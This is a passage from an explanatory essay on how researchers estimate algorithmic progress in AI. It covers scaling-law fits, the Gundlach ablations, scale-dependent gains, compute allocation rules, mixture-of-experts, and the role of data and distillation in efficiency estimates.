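Erdil and Besiroglu used Shapley values, a method from game theory, to divide the credit for the improvement from one model to another. The shares credited to compute and to better methods depend on whether the new compute budget or the new date enters the equation first, so the Shapley value averages over all possible orders. Better methods received between 25 and 70 per cent of the credit, depending on the pair of models, and compute received roughly 30 to 55 per cent. The share for methods was larger in the early years. They account for 65 per cent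 of the improvement from AlexNet to ResNet-50, but only about a third of the improvement from ResNet-50 to the largest models in the data.

Erdil and Besiroglu give two reasons why their estimate of nine months is shorter than the 16 months Hernandez and Brown found. First, even old methods could reach AlexNet's accuracy with a bit more compute, so progress measured there looks slow. Second, re-implementations of old models benefit from modern software libraries, which hides some of the improvement. This could matter only where someone infers compute from hours of chip time, because a faster library doesn't change the number of operations. The first reason is more convincing. In any case, 16 months lies well inside Erdil and Besiroglu's interval of 4 to 25 months.

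Ho and colleagues report that in 2021 Florian Dorner studied progress in reinforcement learning using training curves from Atari video games and simulated robots. Dorner found that the amount of experience needed to reach a fixed score halved every 5 to 18 months, depending on the task and the score, which overlaps with the range for images. But Dorner measured experience by counting the steps an agent took. The compute requirement may have fallen more slowly, because an agent that plans ahead with an internal simulation can save steps by doing more computing between them.

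### From a scaling law to a halving time for language models

The most cited figure for language models comes from the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, a group that includes Erdil and Besiroglu. They take the scaling law L = E + A/N^p + B/D^q and suppose that better methods make each parameter and each token go further, as if the developer had more of them. Effective parameters and effective data grow at steady rates a and b:

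N_eff = N e^(at)

D_eff = D e^(bt)

Putting these into the scaling law in place of N and D gives

L = E + (A/N^p) e^(−ut) + (B/D^q) e^(−vt)

where u = pa and v = qb. All the quantities on the right can now be fitted to data on real models, because each model has a known size, amount of training text and publication date. The rates of progress follow by division: a = u/p and b = v/q. Finally, since compute is about 6ND, effective compute grows at the sum of the two rates, and its doubling time is

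T = ln 2 / (a + b)

In the first version of the study, from March 2024, the fitted values were p = 0.068, q = 0.040, u = 0.004 and v = 0.036. So a is about 0.06 and b is 0.90. Their sum, 0.96, means that effective compute grew 2.6 times a year and doubled in a little under nine months. (Ho and colleagues report a median of 8.4 months from repeated resampling.)

These estimates attribute nearly all the progress to better use of data, but the split between data and parameters is fragile. When resampling raised one rate, it lowered the other, and neither was statistically significantly different from zero, although the combined rate was. Epoch AI's 2026 essay on the subject, by a co-author of the study, adds that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes shifted most of the gain to parameters. Even a firm estimate of the data gain would not separate better algorithms from better text,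 since either can help a model learn more per token.

Ho and colleagues collected more than 400 models from around 200 papers, with scores on two collections of Wikipedia text and an older collection called the Penn Treebank. They could use the 231 models with a known size, training set and date, and kept at most three from any one paper. To choose between about 90 variants of the equation, they repeatedly left out one model, fitted each variant to the others and checked how well it predicted the missing model's score. The preferred variant explained about 91 per cent of the variation in the left-out models' scores. It set E to zero because the data were too poor to estimate it.

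The headline has stayed at about eight months through every version of the study, but the uncertainty around it has not.

| Version of the study | Halving time of the compute requirement | Interval | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024, preferred equation | 8.4 months | 4.5 to 14.3 months (95%) | 2.7× (1.8 to 6.4) |
| March 2024, ten best equations pooled | 7.8 months | 1.5 to 17.6 months (95%) | 2.9× (1.6 to 256) |
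| Conference version, preferred equation | 6.1 months | 3.3 to 11.3 months (90%) | 3.9× (2.1 to 12) |
| Conference version, equations pooled | 7.5 months | 1.7 to 22.5 months (95%) | 3.0× (1.4 to 133) |

The abstract of the conference version gives an estimate of eight months, with an interval of about 2 to 22 months. It calls this a 90 per cent interval, but the text calls it 95 per cent. Epoch AI later recalculated the interval with updated data as 1.5 to 64 times a year, and reported a bug in the original code that made little difference to the numbers.

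The choice of version matters because people quote the intervals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says algorithmic efficiency grows roughly 2 to 6 times a year, based on a 2024 study. That range matches the narrow interval in the top row, which leaves out the uncertainty about which equation is right. Including it mostly widens the interval at the fast end, where Ho and colleagues are sceptical of their own figures. The slow end only falls from 1.8 to 1.4. If the basic form of the equation is right, the data give much stronger evidence against stagnation than they do for choosing between a gain of 3 times a year and one of 10.

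Cruder checks gave broadly similar results. Ho and colleagues took three well-known models and looked for later ones that matched them with less compute. The compute needed halved every 5.9 months for GPT-2's level of performance, every 6.9 months for Gopher's and every 14.9 months for Megatron-LM's. They also used an equation that allowed for different ways of splitting text into tokens, which could have distorted the result, and got a halving time of 8.0 months.

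Longer context is harder to dismiss. A model predicts the next word better when it can use more of the preceding text, and newer models can use more. Ho and colleagues roughly calculate that the yearly effect is 10 to 60 per cent as large as the whole algorithmic gain. They reasonably regard longer context as largely a product of better algorithms, but this means that part of the measured efficiency may come from giving newer models an easier test.

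### Why compute gets most of the credit

Although a halving time of eight months is fast, Ho and colleagues attribute only 5 to 40 per cent of the improvement in language models to algorithms, and 60 to 95 per cent to growth in compute and training data, because compute grew even faster. Training compute doubled about every six months, increasing roughly a million-fold between 2014 and 2023. Extending the algorithmic trend over the same nine years gives a factor of about 22,000. Multiplying the two makes effective compute 22 billion times larger, and physical compute accounts for a little under two-thirds of that growth on a logarithmic scale.

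The share of improvement that comes from better methods depends on the models compared, as it did for images. In the conference version, better methods account for 44 per cent of the improvement from a simple recurrent network of 2012 to an LSTM of 2016, but only 5 per cent from an early transformer in 2018 to GPT-2 in 2019. For GPT-2, OpenAI had mostly made the model bigger and trained it on more text. Ho and colleagues saw no sign that algorithmic progress had slowed after the transformer, so the falling share probably reflects the rapid growth in spending on compute.

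The factor of 22,000 deserves less confidence than the shares. It compounds a monthly rate over nine years, so any error in the rate compounds too. A halving time of 22 months, which is within the pooled interval, would give a factor of only about 30 over the same period. Ho and colleagues never observed a gain as large as 10,000 between any two models in their data, and they warn that the estimate doesn't mean a tiny new model could match a large old one. Gundlach and colleagues tested key inventions from the period in small-scale experiments and could account for less than a tenfold gain.

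### What the fits cannot separate

Newer models are usually also bigger, which makes it difficult for any equation to tell the two influences apart. The problem is easiest to see if one ignores model size and irreducible loss and keeps only the data term. Taking logarithms gives

ln L = ln B − q ln D − vt

Suppose every developer had expanded its training data at the same steady rate g, so that ln D = gt. The logarithm of the loss would then fall by qg + v each year, and researchers could estimate only this sum. A large q with no algorithmic progress would fit the data exactly as well as a small q with rapid progress. Real developers expanded their data at different rates, so the two terms can be estimated separately, but only by using models that were unusually large or small for their date.

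The equation also assumes that the quality of methods depends only on the date, so that a university group and a leading company are equally good in any given year. This assumption is most doubtful for those models. Mertens and colleagues, who let developers differ in their regression, found gaps of up to 27-fold between named companies.

In a short paper, Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, works out what this does to the estimate. Let ε be the amount by which a laboratory's methods are better than the average for their date. The true relationship is then

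ln L = ln B − q ln D − vt − qε

but the researcher fits it without the last term, because nobody can observe ε. If laboratories with better methods also train on more data, the fit gives data the credit for both. The estimate of q comes out too high, and the rate of progress, v/q, too low. If laboratories with better methods use less data, the error runs the other way and progress looks too fast.

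Either pattern is plausible. A company with excellent engineers may be good at both gathering data and designing algorithms. But a company with better algorithms may be able to beat its rivals with a modest training run, and so see no reason to pay for a larger one. Whitfill doesn't claim to know which effect is stronger. But laboratories choose how much compute to use after seeing how well their methods work, so the correlation is unlikely to be exactly zero.

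To see how large the error could be, Whitfill ran simulations using the real dataset sizes and dates from Ho and colleagues' study and an invented spread in the quality of methods. He set the true rate of progress at 45 per cent a year. The standard fit estimated 16.5 per cent a year when the correlation between dataset size and method quality was 0.5, and 93 per cent when it was −0.5. The sizes of these errors depend on the invented spread, and Whitfill warns against taking them literally.

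Controlled experiments hint that Ho and colleagues' estimate of progress may be too high. Other researchers had measured q at about 0.37 in experiments that kept the method the same and changed only the scale, while Ho and colleagues' value was 0.04. Since the rate of progress is v/q, replacing 0.04 with 0.37 makes the growth rate in the exponent about nine times smaller. The yearly gain in data efficiency would then drop from about 2.5 times to 1.1 times, which is hardly any progress.

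Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, and it has weaknesses. It changes q but not v, although the two depend on each other in the fit, and the studies used different models and text. Ho and colleagues also noticed the mismatch and attributed it to the range of their data. About 80 per cent of their models with known compute lie between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP, where the rival published scaling laws have similar slopes and are hard to tell apart. Leaving out the irreducible loss doesn't seem to explain the mismatch, because they got very similar exponents when they put it back. The mismatch therefore remains only partly explained. Because the published intervals take the equation as given, they are too narrow at the slow end as well, but the mismatch doesn't justify dividing the published rate by nine.

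More data of the same kind wouldn't remove the bias. Whitfill suggests running experiments that assign methods and compute at random, or studying chance events that change how much compute a lab uses without changing how good its methods are. Delayed chip deliveries might work, if a researcher could find enough of them.

More data would at least reduce the noise, but it is getting harder to find. A study of this kind needs each model's release date, its performance on a test that has stayed in use for years, and its training compute. Epoch AI notes that developers often don't disclose the compute, and there is too little public information on post-training compute to work out any trend.

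### How Epoch AI weighs the estimates

Epoch AI's 2026 essay collects the available estimates of "software progress", which covers better data as well as better algorithms. For pretraining, the central estimates range from 3 times a year, by Ho and colleagues, to 16 times a year, in a 2025 analysis by Aaron Scher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which combines many tests into one index, estimates 6 times a year. With error bars, the estimates span 1.1 to 300 times a year. The essay's author calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the training compute. Treating that as a month's progress would imply a yearly gain of 5^12, or about 244 million times.

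The author nevertheless thinks that a gain of several times a year is probably right, partly because methods as different as curve-fitting and simple comparisons of models all produce it. This agreement is some evidence, but weaker than it appears, because the studies all use published models whose compute budgets were not randomly assigned, so they could share a bias. The essay also includes a comparison that relies less on statistics. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 had in 2020, but scored substantially higher on the knowledge test MMLU. Estimating how much more compute the older GPT models would have needed to match that score gives a gain of 2 to 5 times a year.

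The author's best guess is higher, at around 10 times a year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50. It covers all of training, including post-training, which the older studies mostly or entirely leave out. Developers may tune models to do well on benchmarks, which would exaggerate progress, but the author makes only a small correction for this. The author admits that the guess is informal and might change from day to day.

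Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pools four published estimates and gets a much lower figure of about 2.5 times a year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. In the main estimate, the compute needed to run a model at a fixed score on a science test falls by a factor of about 3.2 a year. The other three concern training. So the pooled figure and Epoch AI's guess don't measure quite the same thing, and their ranges overlap widely. The lower figure is probably the better guide to general pretraining methods, since Epoch AI's deliberately includes fine-tuning and reasoning training. Even the lower figure counts some gains from better data as algorithmic progress.

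A simple check in Epoch AI's own essay also casts doubt on the higher rate. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. At 10 times a year, the newer model's methods should be about a million times more efficient, compared with about 500 times at Ho and colleagues' rate of 2.8. Both models are transformers, and the essay's author doubts that their design differences could account for a millionfold gain.

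## Did many small inventions produce the gains, or a few large ones?

A gain of about three times a year could come from a steady stream of small inventions, each worth ten or twenty per cent, or from one or two large ones whose benefit grows as developers train bigger models. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which by testing the inventions themselves, in a study released in 2025 and revised in 2026. They wanted to account for the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated. They attribute most of what they can explain to the replacement of the LSTM by the transformer and a correction to how developers divide compute between model size and training text.

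### Removing one component at a time

The first experiments used a transformer with only 3.6 million parameters. Gundlach and colleagues replaced one modern component at a time with an older or rival version, tried several learning rates for each, and measured the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3. They chose 5.3 because it was the lowest loss that every version could reach. That is a poor result, equivalent to a perplexity of about 200.

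| Component | Change | Gain in compute efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | Moved from after each layer's main operation to before it | 1.87× |
| Optimizer | SGD, which uses one learning rate for all weights, to AdamW, which adapts it to each weight | 1.67× |
| Positional encoding, which marks each token's place in the text | Sinusoidal to rotary | 1.44× |
| Activation function, the operation a unit applies to its input | GeLU to SwiGLU | 1.17× |
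| Type of normalisation | LayerNorm to the simpler RMSNorm | 1.09× |
| Learning-rate schedule | Three common schedules | Under 1.05× |

None of these changes doubled efficiency, and their combined gain was smaller than the separate gains in the table suggest. Gundlach and colleagues restored the older activation function, normalisation, positional encoding and schedule together to build a "retro" transformer close to the 2017 design. The modern transformer was only 1.33 times more efficient than this one, while multiplying the separate gains predicts 3.55 times. It was 7.9 times more efficient than an LSTM, while multiplying the gains predicts 21.7 times.

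They explain the shortfall by analogy with a car. A Model T's engine would run worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, so someone who made the swap would overestimate how much engines have improved. The parts of a network are also adjusted to one another, so multiplying gains from separate papers is likely to overestimate progress.

The combined figures are also rough. They come from curves fitted to a series of runs, and comparing individual runs instead changes 1.33 to 2.7 and 7.9 to 5.9. With either method, the combined gain is well below the product of the separate gains.

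Some inventions were too hard to test in such a small model, so Gundlach and colleagues took rough values from other studies: 2 for mixture-of-experts, 3 for better data and 1.6 for better tokenizers. Multiplying these three values and 7.9 together gives about 76, which is 290 times smaller than 22,000.

### A gain that grows with compute

The size of the experiments could explain the missing factor. An improvement that is modest in a small model may be much larger in a big one if the new method's loss falls faster than the old method's as compute grows.

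Suppose that the old method's reducible loss, the part above the irreducible minimum, is a C^(−α), and the new method's is b C^(−β). The new method matches the old one when it uses a smaller budget C′ such that

b C′^(−β) = a C^(−α)

Solving for C′ gives

C′ = (b/a)^(1/β) C^(α/β)

and the compute-equivalent gain is the old budget divided by the new one:

f(C) = C/C′ = (a/b)^(1/β) C^(1−α/β)

If the two exponents are equal, C drops out and the gain is the same at every scale. If β is larger than α, the gain grows with compute. With α/β = 5/6, for example, f(C) grows as C^(1/6), so a million-fold rise in compute makes the gain ten times larger. A method that was 3 times better in a small experiment would be 30 times better in a run with a million times more compute, without any further invention.

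C in this formula is the old method's compute. If C is instead the new method's compute, and the gain is how many times more compute the old method would need to match it, the exponent becomes β/α − 1. In the example that is 1/5, so a million-fold rise in compute makes the gain 16 times larger. Historical totals are measured this second way, because the large models that exist use the new method.

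To measure the exponents, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs, retro transformers and modern transformers at sizes from about 1.6 million parameters to between 20 and 30 million. They used the same web text and tokenizer for every model and tuned the learning rates separately for each family. After subtracting an irreducible loss of 1.9, they fitted exponents of 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for the retro transformer and 0.093 for the modern one.

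The LSTM therefore falls further behind as the target loss gets lower. It needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. Extrapolating to the compute that developers had in 2017 gives a factor of about 77. With these exponents, a million-fold rise in the LSTM's compute makes the modern transformer's lead about 48 times larger. The same rise in the retro transformer's compute multiplies the modern transformer's lead over it by less than two, and Gundlach and colleagues treat that lead as constant. Changing the optimizer also left the slope almost unchanged.

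In the March 2024 version of their study, Ho and colleagues estimated the transformer's advantage at only about sevenfold, or nearly two years of ordinary progress. They warned that this could be too low if the transformer also made it more worthwhile to use more compute. A steeper scaling curve would have that effect.

### How to divide compute between model size and data

The second large change involved no new component. A developer with a fixed compute budget can train a large model on little text or a smaller model on more. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most of any extra compute into the size of the model. In the form that Gundlach and colleagues use, their rule is

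N ∝ C^0.73 and D ∝ C^0.27

so a developer with ten times the compute would train a model 5.4 times larger on 1.9 times as much text.

Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models, with 44 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They found that model size and data should grow in proportion, as *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) recounts. This led to a rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter, known as the Chinchilla rule after their model. Later researchers traced the error in Kaplan's rule to using small models, leaving some parameters out of the count, and using a learning-rate warm-up of the same length at every model size.

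With 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, Kaplan's rule gives a model of about 50 billion parameters trained on 43 billion tokens, less than one token per parameter. For the same compute, the 20-to-1 rule gives a model of about 10 billion parameters trained on 210 billion tokens.

The cost of the mistake grows with scale, which Gundlach and colleagues show by taking Hoffmann's fitted equation as the truth:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

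For the 50-billion-parameter model, the model-size term is only 0.09, while the data term is 0.43, so most of the reducible loss comes from training on too little text. Kaplan's rule increases the amount of text only as C^0.27, so the data term falls as C^(−0.27 × 0.28), or about C^(−0.076). With the best division of compute, the whole reducible loss falls as C^(−0.154). Under the formula for f(C), the gain from switching therefore grows as about C^0.51 in very large runs.

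In smaller runs both terms matter, and the gain doesn't follow a simple power of compute. The full equation gives almost no gain at 10^19 FLOP, a factor of 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22 and about 18 at 10^24. This may partly explain why the mistake lasted two years. It made little difference at the scale where Kaplan and colleagues had tested their rule, and large runs were expensive to repeat. The historical gain is less certain than the equation suggests, because outsiders don't know which rule, if any, the developers of many older models followed.

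### Adding up eleven years

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate these results to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which they take as the compute frontier for 2023. Their frontier follows the trend among notable models rather than the largest run of each year.

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the total on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to a transformer scaled by Kaplan's rule | 352× | 72% |
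| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7× | 16% |
| Everything else, including mixture-of-experts | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | 3,360× | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes make up 88 per cent of the total. The split between them is less certain, because the factor of 3.7 uses Hoffmann's exponent of 0.154, while the rest of the calculation uses the much smaller exponents from the experiments. With an exponent of 0.089, the same drop in loss would give a factor of about 9. This would reduce the gain attributed to the other change but leave their product at about 1,300, because that figure comes from the comparison between the LSTM and a well-balanced retro transformer.

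Gundlach and colleagues' abstract for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, still gives an earlier total of 6,930 for the same period, 2012 to 2023, with close to 90 per cent of it from scale-dependent changes. The total fell by half between versions while the share hardly changed, which is some reason to trust the share more.

The estimate of 22,000 is 6.5 times the latest total of 3,360. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, better tokenizers, errors in the exponents or a long tail of small inventions could explain the gap. The true gap may be wider, because the estimate covers about nine years and the total covers eleven. The estimate implies gains of 2.8 times a year, against 2.1 for the total, and 2.8 times a year for eleven years would come to more than 80,000. On a logarithmic scale, the reconstruction therefore explains most of the measured progress.

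### Why the rate depends on the reference method

If most of the gain grows with compute, the rate of algorithmic progress depends on the baseline chosen. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a developer who trains the same kind of mixture-of-experts transformer every year, each time with more compute. Compared with an LSTM, the efficiency of these models grows by about 63 per cent a year. Compared with an ordinary transformer, they are always twice as efficient, so the growth rate is zero. Both calculations are correct. The first rate is positive because the advantage of the transformer, invented in 2017, grows with compute, even though the developer invents nothing new.

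Algorithmic progress measured against the LSTM could appear rapid for as long as compute kept rising, even if new methods were arriving more slowly. Studies that fit one trend to many years of models can mistake this growth for a rapid pace of invention, because their earliest models are mostly LSTMs and other recurrent networks, and they assume that a year of progress has the same value at every scale.

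The rate also depends on the size of the model. For a training run of 10^16 FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of perhaps 20-fold, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement that Moore's law would give over ten years. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* summarises their results as growth of 1.5 times a year at small scale and 2.5 times at the frontier.

*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from the research organisation Forethought in August 2026, makes a similar comparison with figures from an earlier version of the study. In it, the efficiency gain from 2017 to 2025 is 21,400 times if compute grows as it did in reality, and 155 times if compute stays at 10^18 FLOP. Efficiency doubles about every seven months in the first case and every thirteen in the second. Even the slower rate comes almost entirely from the switch to the transformer. Small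 laboratories have therefore gained much less from better algorithms than large ones, and a small laboratory that already used transformers in 2018 has gained very little from the architectural changes in this list.

### How far small experiments can be trusted

The largest of these training runs used roughly 2 × 10^17 FLOP, and the final experiments took three days on eight 2017-model GPUs. The total for 2023 depends on extrapolating the fitted lines across almost five more orders of magnitude of compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by a co-author of the 22,000-fold estimate, describes a similar extrapolation in an earlier version as heroic and notes that the effect of scale might itself change with scale.

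Small errors in slope become large when extrapolated this far. Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the LSTM and transformer exponents by 25 per cent either way, while holding the loss at 10^16 FLOP at its measured value. The total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860, which includes the estimate they were trying to explain. The two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain throughout this range. The experiment therefore gives stronger support to the claim that a few changes produced most of the gain than to any particular total.

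Gundlach and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.093 for the transformer, and another group using the same tokenizer and slightly different data found similar values, from 0.092 to 0.106. The LSTM's exponent is less certain, because few people have studied how LSTMs scale, while developers spent years learning how to scale transformers. Gundlach and colleagues tried to be fair to the LSTM. They turned off dropout, which randomly disables units during training, after finding that this cut one LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. They also used one layer, since two did worse at every size. But better settings might still exist. Researchers long thought SGD was far worse for training transformers than Adam, the optimizer from which AdamW derives, until a 2025 study nearly closed the gap by choosing SGD's settings carefully.

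Among earlier studies, one from 2021 on speech models also found that transformers scale more steeply than LSTMs, while several others found that changing the architecture or optimizer hardly affects the scaling exponent. These findings are compatible if only a few changes alter the exponent. Settling the question would require training a well-tuned LSTM with at least 10^20 FLOP, which nobody has a commercial reason to do.

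### Are mixture-of-experts models a third large change?

Gundlach and colleagues didn't train any mixture-of-experts models, but assumed a constant gain of 2 based on earlier studies with varied results. Two found gains below 2, one of them well below, and another found larger gains but didn't compare models at equal compute. The assumption now looks doubtful, because *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) presents a scaling law in which the advantage of mixture-of-experts models over ordinary, "dense" transformers grows with compute. The law predicts a gain of more than 7 at 10^22 FLOP for a model that uses 3.1 per cent of its experts on each token, about the proportion in DeepSeek-V3. It was accurate for designs more efficient than any used to fit it, which gives it some support, but the gain at 10^22 FLOP is again a prediction.

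Forethought cites this result along with another study's estimate of 20 times at 10^20 FLOP, and concludes that the gain is probably larger than 2 and dependent on scale. The two estimates are hard to reconcile, since the larger gain appears at the smaller budget. Part of the difficulty is that mixture-of-experts designs vary. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) lists several design choices, such as how many experts are active and how many are shared by all tokens, and finds that their effects on the loss depend on one another and aren't always monotonic. Not every analysis finds a steeper curve, either. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) describes conditions in which adding experts mainly changes the constant in the scaling law and leaves the exponent unchanged.

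If the gain were 7 instead of 2, the total for 2023 would rise from 3,360 to nearly 12,000, and changes with a constant gain would supply only about 3 per cent of it on a logarithmic scale. That would strengthen the case that a few large changes, in this case three, dominate. A gain of 7 is probably too high for 2023, because developers learned to use many small experts mostly after that date. A constant factor of 2 is probably too low for progress since then.

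### What the reconstruction leaves out

The list of tested inventions is short and ends in the first half of 2023. A commenter on Byrnes's essay, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, named more than a dozen techniques from recent Chinese models that are missing from the list, including an optimizer called Muon, which the commenter estimated gives a gain of about 2 times. One of the study's authors replied that these techniques are important but fall outside the period it covers. Even allowing for some of them, Byrnes guesses that changes to the core learning algorithm have added less than a factor of ten since the transformer, or around 30 per cent a year.

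Byrnes also noticed that an earlier version of the reconstruction accounted for the whole 22,000-fold estimate without including methods that let models use longer stretches of text. Those methods should have lowered perplexity too. The revised total falls short of the estimate, so they could explain some of the difference. The experiments could not have detected this gain because every model processed only 128 tokens at a time.

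The study also leaves out fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, because it measures only how well a model predicts text. Forethought suspects that reasoning training depends on scale, since a model must sometimes succeed before a developer can reward success, but acknowledges that there is no conclusive evidence. Epoch AI points out that capabilities improved over the year before its essay without much growth in training compute, which can't be explained by old inventions becoming more valuable with scale. The essay's author thinks better data is the more likely cause, but accepts that scale-dependent changes explain a good part of the earlier trend.

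### Better algorithms that need more compute

Economic models of AI progress usually take effective compute as their measure of capability:

C = A × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms, T the training compute and C now stands for capability. An appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* argues that this equation is wrong for AI, because past progress has favoured large training runs. It offers an extreme alternative:

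C = min(A, T) × T

Suppose T is 100, in arbitrary units. Raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, as in the usual model. Raising A further to 1,000 adds nothing, because there isn't enough compute to make use of the better algorithms. If T then doubles to 200, capability rises fourfold, to 40,000. A researcher who used the first equation would attribute half of that rise, on a logarithmic scale, to algorithmic progress, even though the algorithms hadn't changed.

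The evidence against a constant gain is good, but experiments at this scale can't conclusively prove that the usual equation is wrong, which is how the appendix presents the results of Gundlach and colleagues. The alternative equation is an illustration, and nobody has fitted it to data. It matters mainly for forecasts in which AI systems improve algorithms while the supply of chips stays fixed.

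The same appendix gives a reason to doubt that algorithms must work this way. Compute grew throughout the period, so researchers had much more reason to look for methods that work well in large runs than to perfect small ones. If compute had stayed fixed, they might have kept finding ways to use it better, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. We can't tell from the historical record which explanation is right, because compute never stopped growing.

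## How much comes from better data and from copying stronger models?

Gundlach and colleagues trained every model on the same web text, so they took their factor of 3 for better data from other work. The factor may be larger for benchmark scores than for loss, because a developer can choose text that prepares a model for the kinds of questions a benchmark contains.

### How better data saves compute

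Training on a token takes about six operations per parameter, whether the token comes from a textbook or from spam. Developers can save compute by replacing tokens from which the model learns little with tokens from which it learns more.

The simplest way to improve training data is to filter it. Most open training sets start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and one widely used set keeps only about 1 per cent of it. Developers often use a small classifier that scores each page by its resemblance to a reference set of good writing. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) reports that training on the selected pages can produce a better model than training on the reference set, even when the reference set is large enough to train on. It attributes the benefit to clean text being easier to learn from, rather than to the pages' resemblance to the reference set. If training were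 perfect, a model meant for messy text would do best by learning from messy text.

Developers also pay experts to write examples of things that web pages rarely contain, such as a doctor's reasoning toward a diagnosis. Alternatively, they have an existing model write the examples. This synthetic data can supply thousands of worked problems on a topic where the web has a handful.

Distillation goes further, by training a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". In the strict sense, the student learns to match the probabilities that the teacher gives to every possible word. Its loss on each word is

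L = −Σ tᵢ log sᵢ

where tᵢ is the teacher's probability for word i and sᵢ the student's. Sanh, Debut and colleagues (2019), in *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT*, illustrate this with BERT, a Google language model that predicts hidden words. Asked to complete a sentence about the beginning of a beautiful something, BERT favours "day" and "life" but also gives some probability to "future", "story" and "world". Ordinary training would count one of these as right and the rest as wrong, while a student learns from the whole list at once. People now also say "distillation" when a developer simply fine-tunes on text that a stronger model wrote, which requires no access to its probabilities.

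### The teacher's missing compute

DistilBERT is the usual historical example of copying a stronger model. It has half as many layers as BERT and 40 per cent fewer parameters, yet it scored 77.0 on the GLUE language tests, 97 per cent of BERT's 79.5. Sanh and colleagues built it by copying every second layer of BERT and then training the copy to imitate the original. Starting from random weights instead lowered the score by 3.7 points, and leaving out the loss that matches BERT's probabilities lowered it by 3.0. Leaving out ordinary word prediction lowered it by only 0.3. The copied weights and the probability matching, which mattered most, both require an already trained BERT.

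Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* says that training DistilBERT took 3 per cent of the compute used to train BERT, and Epoch AI's later essay on software progress restates this as a thirty- to forty-fold saving. The original DistilBERT paper doesn't support this comparison, because it gives no compute figure for BERT. Sanh and colleagues compared DistilBERT's 720 chip-hours with 24,576 for RoBERTa, a later and much more heavily trained model. DistilBERT did take 3 per cent of RoBERTa's chip-hours, but the model it nearly matched in score was BERT.

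Even a correct figure for the student's training compute would leave out most of the compute used to produce the model. Epoch AI lists three uses of compute in distillation: training the student, training the teacher and running the teacher to produce its outputs. Policies that use compute to decide which models need scrutiny typically count only the student's training.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a student with 10 billion parameters learns from 2 trillion tokens, all written by a teacher with 100 billion parameters. The teacher itself had trained on 10 trillion tokens. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter per token, compared with six for training, so the three costs are

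- 6 × 10^10 × 2 × 10^12 = 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP to train the student;
- 2 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^12 = 4 × 10^23 FLOP to write the text;
- 6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train the teacher.

Suppose also that a developer without a teacher would need 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP to reach the student's score.

| What the developer counts | Compute (FLOP) | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Student's training | 1.2 × 10^23 | 10× |
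| Student's training and teacher's outputs | 5.2 × 10^23 | 2.3× |
| The same, plus a tenth of the teacher's training | 1.12 × 10^24 | 1.07× |
| The same, plus all of the teacher's training | 6.52 × 10^24 | 0.18× |

The tenfold gain disappears if we divide the teacher's compute among ten students, and becomes a large loss if there is only one student. A company that can rent someone else's teacher can ignore that compute, since it pays only for the outputs. But the tenfold figure is wrong as a measure of how much methods have improved, because most of the compute has only moved to another model.

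The compute needed to generate synthetic data varies widely. Epoch AI estimates that generating the synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about 25 per cent as much compute as pretraining it, which is unusually high. But about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Draft guidelines from the European Commission count the compute used for data curation and teacher models, and *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) supports this. Epoch AI's compute estimates, however, leave out synthetic data, so studies that rely on them will tend to record distillation as algorithmic progress.

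### Is most algorithmic progress data progress?

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), the AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that forecasters label any progress that compute can't explain as "algorithmic", but that a large part of it comes from better data. In Millidge's experience, few changes to the algorithms themselves have had a massive effect in recent years, apart from reasoning training and "mid-training" (a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning), which both depend heavily on their datasets.

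Millidge's main example is Qwen3, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It has nearly the same architecture and training set-up as Meta's Llama 2 from 2023 but performs vastly better. Llama 2 was trained mostly on loosely filtered web pages, while Qwen3's training included huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Millidge likens Qwen3's training to drilling a child for an exam from birth. Llama 2 would probably do better on questions about obscure forum posts from 2008, but the tests used to compare models don't cover such material.

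Scale AI and Surge AI, which sell human-written training data, each had revenue of around $1 billion, most of it apparently from large AI laboratories. These laboratories also buy detailed replicas of popular websites for models to practise tasks on.

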